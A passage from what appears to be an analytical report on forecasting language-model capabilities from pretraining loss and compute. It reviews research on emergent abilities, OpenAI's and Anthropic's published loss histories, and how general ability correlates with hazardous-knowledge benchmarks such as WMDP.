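The loss itself can also change suddenly on some examples without a sudden change in the average. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and tracked the loss on individual examples. Groups of examples improved abruptly at different times, but the average loss fell smoothly. Grouping the examples by their loss curves separated the digit positions. To find when the model learned to carry a digit, the researchers also had to split each change in loss by the direction in which the parameters had moved.

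In a large run, learning an ability could barely change the average loss. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.0002. When Luo and colleagues repeated runs with different random starts, the loss varied by about 0.001, five times as much.

### Loss thresholds

The level of loss may indicate when to expect a jump in ability, even if loss can't reveal the jump as it happens. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K,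 and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues then repeated the test on MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics, which should have removed the jump if Schaeffer's explanation applied. The probability of the correct option still stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, improved earlier. Lower is better, but with four options a model can lower its score to 0.75 without knowing anything about the questions. A model that always answers A with certainty scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models got there only after the threshold.

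This is good evidence that harsh metrics don't explain every jump. It is weaker evidence for a general threshold at a loss of 2.2, since the four benchmarks cover only two kinds of test, each in two languages. The figure is also specific to one training mixture and one tokenizer, and the researchers could not check it on other model families. Above all, they found the threshold by testing models that had already passed it.

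### Sampling until something works

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure success rates that ordinary tests record as zero. Their method, PassUntil, has the model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds a set number of times, usually once or twice, or reaches 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. They then fitted these rates with nearly the same formula that OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming scores, but with the number of parameters in place of compute.

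Hu and colleagues used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. They predicted a success rate of 5.987% on the HumanEval programming problems, and the model achieved 5.990%. That precision must be partly luck, because the same method was 3% off for a second series of models and 19% too high on a task that involved guessing films from emoji. The extrapolation was also short. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest of the smaller models.

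The formula failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success grew faster and faster relative to the formula. (On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts.) Long chains of steps can't explain this acceleration, because Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, the whole chain improves more and more slowly relative to it. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, one of which is useless in small models but overtakes the others in large ones. If so, a curve fitted to early progress describes the wrong mechanism. Their only test of this idea was to show that a curve with two mechanisms fits better, but a curve with more adjustable numbers usually does.

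PassUntil needs an automatic check of every attempt, and it does not work on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses far outnumber rare real successes. The number of attempts it needs also grows quickly with the number of steps in a task. A model with a 50% chance of succeeding at each step of a 20-step task would need about a million attempts per success. That may be feasible for a short program, but not for a task where each attempt takes several hours.

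Loss helped with the hardest problems, where small models never succeeded. Hu and colleagues forecast the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate. They could make this conversion only because they had measured how loss was related to success on easier problems, and they stress that no one can deduce a success rate from a loss without such measurements.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

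A model that fails a task may be close to learning it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that after fine-tuning on a task, models begin to beat chance at a higher loss, that is, earlier in their development. More fine-tuning examples shift the starting point further. The researchers describe the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

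where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance and E is the loss at which improvement begins. They model the shift as

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples. A, B, k, α and C are all fitted. To forecast when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning, they extend the second formula down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt.

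They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, an open model, which were at or very near chance on four benchmarks. They then compared the forecasts with results from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four forecasts of E were within 0.1 of the true value. They also left out later checkpoints to measure how early the method would have worked.

| Benchmark | Compute at onset, relative to the most-trained checkpoint needed |
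|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Of these methods, this one is the most useful to a developer because it forecast a rise from models that showed almost no sign of the ability. However, the tolerance of 0.1 in loss is wide. On the invented loss curve from earlier with c = 1.70, lowering the loss from 2.10 to 2.00 takes about seven times the compute, which is more than any lead time in the table. Many of the actual errors were much smaller, though.

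Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that Llama 2 would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody has trained such a model on the same data, so the forecast remains untested.

The onset also depends on the training text. A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on a different mixture, began to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, with both losses measured on the same web pages. The method predicted this order correctly, but someone who knew only the losses and the first series' threshold would have expected the ability too late. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that must combine many skills, which describes much of what makes a model hazardous.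 (The 2026 jump in hacking ability comes up under hazardous capabilities.)

### Training the same model many times

All these forecasts assume that the same training recipe always produces the same ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025; not the Zhao and colleagues who tested language models as forecasters), tested this by repeating runs with different random starts. For one task, the team trained models of each size 200 times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

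Random variation between training runs can make an ability seem to appear abruptly. Suppose a model of one size learns a task in 30% of runs and a larger one in 70%. A developer who trains each size once will see the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed 49% of the time, and might conclude that the ability requires the larger size.

For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open language model, replaced the weights in its last layers with random numbers, and continued its training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each setting. When questions made up 10% of the text, the runs of the 500-million-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its models did not give answers in the required form, and the other scored 25% or better. The runs also split when the researchers measured the loss on the answers,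 but the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak.

This is the clearest evidence that a model's loss can look smooth and ordinary whether or not the model has a particular ability. The evidence is limited because retraining the last layers differs from a full pretraining run, and post-training can usually teach a model to answer in the right format. The 1.5-billion-parameter version also scored at least about chance level in every run, so randomness probably matters most for abilities that a model can only just learn.

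Full pretraining runs show a similar pattern. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open model family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned sooner on average, but the timing varied between runs, and the probability of the correct answer rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next.

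Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens the model uses for a prediction. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the checkpoint after the leap into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the missing performance. A forecaster who could watch those patterns form might get some warning of the leap.

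### A signal from inside the model

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for such a warning in very small models trained on an artificial language. The ability studied was again continuing a repeated sequence. This ability depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that component as an alarm. Across 30 runs with identical settings, the alarm predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. The best possible alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the ability was already appearing.

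Howe then looked for cases where the method fails. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all ten runs that could not gain the ability. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required early signs of the behaviour. Changing the learning rate or batch size altered the lead time by a factor of more than two, but the ability still tended to appear at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe fixed that rule in advance and tested it on five new runs at another learning rate, and the ability appeared within the predicted range in all five.

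The testing is careful, but it covers only one ability, and researchers already knew its precursor. Howe points out that most worrying abilities have no known precursor, and that a frontier developer has only one training run, with no comparison runs in which the ability cannot form.

### What each forecast requires

| Method | What the forecaster needs | How far ahead it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Models that succeed occasionally, an automatic check, up to 100,000 attempts per problem | About 2.6 times the compute |
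| Fine-tuning | Checkpoints' weights, examples of the task with solutions | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
| Repeated training | Dozens of runs of the same recipe | Gives the odds at sizes already tested |
| Internal signal | Access to the model's attention, a known precursor, runs to calibrate the alarm | About the last 15% of the time before onset |

Loss and compute can help predict when an ability will appear, but only once someone has found the loss at which it appears. If that threshold is 2.2, both invented loss curves from earlier reach it at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so the uncertainty in the irreducible loss hardly matters. The threshold has to come from tests of models trained on similar text, either models that already have the ability or fine-tuned versions of models that lack it. For an ability that no model has yet shown, the threshold can't be found from a list of losses alone.

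## Compute, loss and capability across released models

The experiments on small models stopped before post-training, and their targets were well short of the frontier. Released models have been through every stage of training, and outsiders have tested them on many benchmarks. Comparing them provides evidence on the second link, from loss to capability, by showing how closely a finished model's abilities follow its pretraining loss when post-training also differs. The comparison also tests whether capability can be predicted directly from training compute, without using the loss.

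### Compute and benchmark scores

In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well training compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench, using published results for 11 model architectures that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. When he extrapolated to ten times the compute, his forecasts of the average score on the harder tasks were fairly accurate, typically off by 6 percentage points. His forecasts for individual tasks were much less accurate, typically off by 18 points.

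Yangjun Ruan and colleagues compared about 100 public models in the same year. A single underlying capability score accounted for about 80% of the variation between models on standard benchmarks. Within a family of models trained by the same recipe, that score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

Here S is the capability score, and the slope θ_f and starting level ν_f are specific to the family f. A forecaster who knows a run's compute therefore also needs results from smaller models in the same family. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, using a curve fitted to weaker models. However, that forecast relied on GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, which can't be measured until the model exists.

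Scores on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, show the same pattern. The compute figures below are 6ND, calculated from the developers' published model sizes and token counts.

| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²² | 98.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 113.6 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 111.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 115.4 |
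| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |

In the Llama 2 family, ten times the compute added 15 points. In the Llama 3.1 family, the step from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 10 points for about nine times the compute, but the next factor of six added only 3.5, so even within a family the line can bend. Comparisons between families are much worse. Falcon 180B used more than four times the compute of Llama 2 70B and scored slightly lower. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored 4 points higher. (Epoch AI's 90% intervals for those two overlap, so they may be about equally capable, but that would still be a tenfold difference in what their developers got out of the compute.)

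### Algorithmic efficiency

Some of this difference arises because developers keep finding better data, model designs and training methods, so newer models need less compute to reach a given result. These improvements are called gains in algorithmic efficiency. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given loss had been halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 study behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues used capability scores and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. A higher figure makes sense because capability scores, unlike losses, include the benefits of post-training.

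A forecaster can allow for these gains by converting compute into effective compute,

C_eff = C × g^t

where g is the yearly gain and t is the number of years since the models used in the fit. For a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, the lower estimate gives 4 × 10²⁶ and the higher one 1.8 × 10²⁷. The two differ by a factor of 4.5, and the gap widens every year. Individual developers can also be far from the average. At a sixfold yearly gain, the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 account for a factor of only about 2.

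Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that compute has become an even worse guide to capability. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some much less, and outsiders had often overestimated their compute. Some of the models under 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier. A model under that limit used at most 2.6 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 129 on the ECI. The Claude models released between February and July 2026 score between 152 and 162.

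Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities, so pretraining loss now reflects a model's ability much better than total training compute does. He thinks a developer could conceivably stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Anthropic didn't disclose figures for individual models, so outsiders can't use its disclosure to work out how efficiency changed from one Claude model to the next.

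If developers keep compute secret, a forecaster can use release dates instead. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure, such as a rating based on human comparisons of models' answers. The paper's forecasts used a method that starts from the release date. They predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by early 2026, when the leading models were solving a little over 80%. This was a respectable forecast of the frontier, but a regulator can't use the method to predict whether a particular run will produce a frontier model.

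### OpenAI's loss history

In November 2026, Pachocki published base-model losses for OpenAI's main models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code. The table gives some of these losses, with each model's score on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. The GPT-3.5 loss is from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the GPT-4 loss is from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other figures are from 机器之心.

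| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options for each token, and the unreleased model had a perplexity of 2.1. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed for years. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5.5's loss was close to GPT-4.5's.

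Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted the loss history with two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because the fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from at most 13 points. METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

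Pachocki also wrote, as overfeed.news reports, that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that people should expect further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. When the loss would reach that range depends almost entirely on which slope one extends. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, it would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four at the recent slope, or in about 17 and 28 months, respectively, at the earlier slope.

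It is harder to judge whether those losses will bring the abilities Pachocki expects. OpenAI matched past abilities to losses after seeing both. In a comment quoted on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Loss thresholds for emergent abilities have the same weakness.

### Anthropic's loss history

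Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own losses, going back to the first Claude. 机器之心 gives these values, including those for three models that Anthropic had not released.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
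| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
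| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third the size of OpenAI's, but each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Even the slopes need some care, because a test set made up mostly of easily predicted tokens has a low loss with less room to fall. Over their whole histories, the two companies' losses have fallen by similar proportions, 26% from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's unreleased model and 28% from Claude 1 to Anthropic's.

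Anthropic's loss shows weaker signs of a break in trend in 2026. It fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.031 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. (Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, dates from November, and using that date lowers the recent rate to 0.022.) If the line ends at the unreleased November model instead, the recent rate is about 0.04 a year, twice the rate before Mythos Preview. According to Techkoll, METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's had been relatively flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling.

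### Models with the same loss and different scores

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models with similar losses but clearly different capabilities. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, but their AECI scores rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score between 130 and 140.5. Kaplan attributes such gaps mainly to RL.

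Epoch AI's independent scores show the same mismatches as Anthropic's index. Anthropic's index could be biased because the company tests Claude models in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

| Model | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 132.9 | 134.3 |
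| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140.5 | 141.8 |

Epoch AI's list also has larger gaps than the ones Kaplan chose. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which have similar losses, are 27 points apart, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are 21 points apart. Among open models, DeepSeek-R1 scores almost 7 points more than DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek built both from the same base model and their pretraining loss is therefore the same.

The error formula in the first section used an invented spread of 10 points among models with equal loss. These pairs suggest that 10 is too low for comparisons across several years, or between models that had large-scale RL and models that did not. It is probably too high for models that one developer makes within a few months of each other. Anthropic's history lists seven models from June to November 2026 with both a loss and an AECI score. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss has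 the higher score. In the other pair, the unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower.

These seven models allow a rough test of a forecast. A straight line fitted to all of them except the unreleased November model rises about 5 AECI points for each 0.01 drop in loss. At the November model's loss, the line predicts a score of 184.8, which is 1.5 points below the actual score of 186.3. A line fitted to the dates in the table instead does at least as well, predicting 185.7, so this one forecast can't show that knowing the loss helps once the date is known. Score differences between models dated within a month of each other are better evidence. Opus 5.5 and the unreleased September model are 4 points apart, and the one with the lower loss has the higher score.

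However, the line fitted to losses is badly wrong for older models. At a loss of 0.279, it predicts a score of 157, but the three Sonnets scored between 130 and 140.5. A conversion from loss to capability seems to work well only while a developer's post-training stays much the same.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), measured how quickly it goes out of date among open models. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each base model on recent text that it could not have trained on. He then fitted

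ECI = α − βL + γt

where L is the loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, t is the release date, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The open frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of its progress would have happened without any improvement in loss. Two models with the same loss released 18 months apart would differ by about 10 points.

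This is the most useful evidence on the second link for released models, because Ivanov included every reasoning model with a known ECI score and an available base model, except one that was too large for his machine, rather than picking pairs to illustrate an argument. However, the fit has not yet been tested on new models, and its date term combines every improvement other than loss. Ivanov is also unsure how well the fit applies to closed models. It probably understates some of the gaps at OpenAI. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5, the gain was 18 points a year at a similar loss, but GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came when developers first added large-scale RL.

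A conversion also applies only to one index, and sometimes only to one edition of it. Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's score from 11 evaluations, after using 25 for earlier launches, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the scores of all the models on the new chart changed slightly. The AECI and the ECI agree closely for models from 2024 and early 2025 but diverge at the highest scores. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, the AECI rises by 29 points and the ECI by 21. Combining a slope from one index with scores from the other would give a wrong answer, and the error would not be obvious.

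### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The simplest explanation for the break in 2026 is that OpenAI had put off improving its base models and then caught up. During the flat years, its big gains came from RL. OpenAI could already reach a much lower loss in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, a larger model, but o3, released two months later, had a loss close to GPT-4o's. Counting only models that set a new low, loss fell by about 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. By this measure, OpenAI sped up by about a third rather than sevenfold.

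On the other hand, GPT-5.5's loss was still close to GPT-4.5's in April 2026, so almost all of the later improvement appeared in released models within seven months. This could reflect a sudden advance or a long effort that happened to finish then.

A scaling law gives some idea of how large the improvement was. Suppose OpenAI's loss followed L = aC^b + c, with b = −0.15 as in the earlier worked example. The increase in effective compute needed to lower the loss from 0.876 to 0.761 then depends on the irreducible loss c, which outsiders don't know.

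| Irreducible loss c (invented) | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11 times |
| 0.60 | 36 times |
| 0.65 | 114 times |

About 21 months separate the two models. Over that time, a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would multiply effective compute by about 22, and a run five times as large would raise that factor to 110. With these constants, ordinary progress and a larger run could produce the whole fall without any speed-up in research. With the older estimate of 2.8-fold a year, the same run would give a factor of only about 30, and the higher values of c would require something more. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would do much to settle the question, because a delayed scale-up moves a developer along its curve of loss against compute, while better methods lower the curve.

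Another possibility is that research has become faster, perhaps because AI systems now do so much of the work. Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress makes this plausible. But AI also does much of the work at Anthropic, where the change in loss is far smaller. A general speed-up might explain a doubling at both companies, and catching up might explain the rest of OpenAI's break.

The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about changes in capability scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that was still active in late 2026. Taken separately, OpenAI's ECI growth roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Coding agents, which many people credit for Anthropic's change, were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. The blogger therefore asks whether both companies got the same benefit from large-scale RL at different times. The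 argument does not concern loss, but it is a good reason not to treat every break in a trend as a sign that AI is accelerating its own development.

The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures its loss on code, which may exaggerate progress because recent models train with more focus on code. Ivanov found evidence that this effect is not large. He measured loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three results correlated strongly across his 19 open models, and his estimate of progress barely changed whichever one he used. This supports using code as a test, but it can't show how OpenAI changed its training mixture in 2026.

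The flat years might also be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 per old token. That would be a clear improvement in 2024, and it would make the later acceleration look less dramatic. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small. This adds noise, but much of it cancels when comparing two models because both are tested on the same text.

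Catching up probably explains a large part of the break, since it fits both the long flat period and the milder change at Anthropic. Faster research may also have contributed, but we can't distinguish the two from the losses alone.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden change in the loss trend should also appear in capability scores. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at the corresponding time in either the ECI or METR's own index, the MCI.

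The arbitrary units of an index can't account for this. Suppose a model's score were some smooth function f of its loss and nothing else. By the chain rule, the score would change at the rate

dS/dt = f′(L) × dL/dt

If the score were a function f of the loss L alone, its slope would be f′(L) times the slope of the loss. The loss is the same just before and just after the break, so f′(L) is too, and a sevenfold increase in the slope of the loss would produce a sevenfold increase in the slope of the score, whatever the function. Nothing like that happened, so the score must depend heavily on something other than the loss.

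OpenAI's models gained capability faster when their loss was hardly moving. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points in 11 months while the loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points in 19 months while the loss fell by 0.141. More broadly, Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, in the middle of the flat period in OpenAI's losses.

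In a research note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested that the missing factor might be differences in how well models use additional output tokens, meaning how much they gain from writing out a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. Improvement in that skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss barely changes. The ECI and MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores on both reflect the skill as well as the loss. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the balance between the two has differed over time in OpenAI's models.

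This idea has some support. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. It found none, and a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggested that recent RL had not focused on such a restricted setting. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's post mentions an OpenAI finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning. METR's idea could be tested directly by checking whether benchmarks that limit the output show a break in 2026 even though the ECI does not, as they should if loss mostly determines what a model can do without a long chain of reasoning.

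The explanation requires the two kinds of progress to offset each other. Suppose OpenAI's score had been rising by 14 points a year, with 1 point from lower loss and 13 from better use of output tokens. If the contribution from loss then rose to 7 points, the total would stay at 14 only if the other contribution fell to 7. That might happen if a company moved people and compute from RL to pretraining, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did. The offset needn't be exact, because the intervals on individual ECI scores are often 2 or 3 points on each side and the period since the break is short. METR describes notes like this one as unfinished and less reviewed than its research reports.

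### What a list of finished models leaves open

The two histories together cover fewer than 30 models, and those models are not independent. A developer reuses its data, code and methods from one generation to the next, so seven Claude models from the same six months provide much less evidence than seven models from seven companies. Loss, RL compute, data quality and scores also all improve together over time, which makes it hard to tell from so few cases which changes caused which.

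The developers also chose which models to finish and which to publish. A developer may have dropped a model that reached a low loss but gained little from post-training, and the histories of released models would then make loss look like a more reliable predictor of capability than it is. Developers also choose how much RL to use, and may put the most into their most promising base models, which would make a given drop in loss appear to add more capability than it does by itself.

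The histories provide no evidence on the first link, because every model in them had finished pretraining. They contain no losses from partway through a run, no forecasts made in advance and no planned training lengths. A regulator could not look up a half-trained model's loss in these tables, because that loss would still fall when the developer lowered the learning rate. For the second link, developers could make the data far more useful by adding each model's pretraining compute, RL compute and benchmark scores from before RL. Outsiders could then separate what the base model contributed from what post-training added.

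## Evidence on hazardous capabilities

Even a perfect forecast of a model's general capability would not establish whether it could help make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or do AI research on its own. That depends on the third link, from general capability to hazard, and the evidence for this link differs considerably between the three fields.

Developers already rely on this link when they decide how much safety testing a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on common practice among leading developers, describes three kinds of assessment. In the least demanding, the developer compares a new model with one it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it adds little biological risk. A more demanding assessment tests for one skill that experts think attackers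 lack, such as guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. In the most realistic kind, novices attempt a simulated attack, with or without the model's help, and the developer measures how much the help raises their success rate.

A forecast from loss or compute can at best replace the comparison with an older model. The Forum says this comparison is usually enough for models behind the frontier, but warns that two models with similar general scores can differ in a narrow field that matters to an attacker.

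### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

The most common test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared WMDP scores with the general ability of 26 chat models. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one general score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by general score matched their ranking by WMDP score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. They repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the general score for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

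| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Hacking | 0.860 | 0.857 |

(Ren and colleagues give these figures with a minus sign because they count hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety.)

These correlations are strong. For comparison, the average correlation between two of the ordinary benchmarks was 0.675, though this is a little unfair because a score that combines 12 benchmarks is less noisy than any one of them. Compute alone ranked the models very well, which is encouraging for an outsider who knows little else about a run.

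The correlations are less useful for telling similar models apart. If 0.875 were an ordinary correlation, a forecast of biological knowledge from general ability would still typically be off by 48% of the spread among all the models. That spread was very wide, since the largest models had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. If a regulator compared only frontier models, their general ability varied a third as much, and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.52.

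Some of the correlation may also come from skill at taking tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. One open model scored 54.67% when it saw only the answer options. More capable models are probably better at spotting such clues, so their scores may rise faster than their knowledge of biology.

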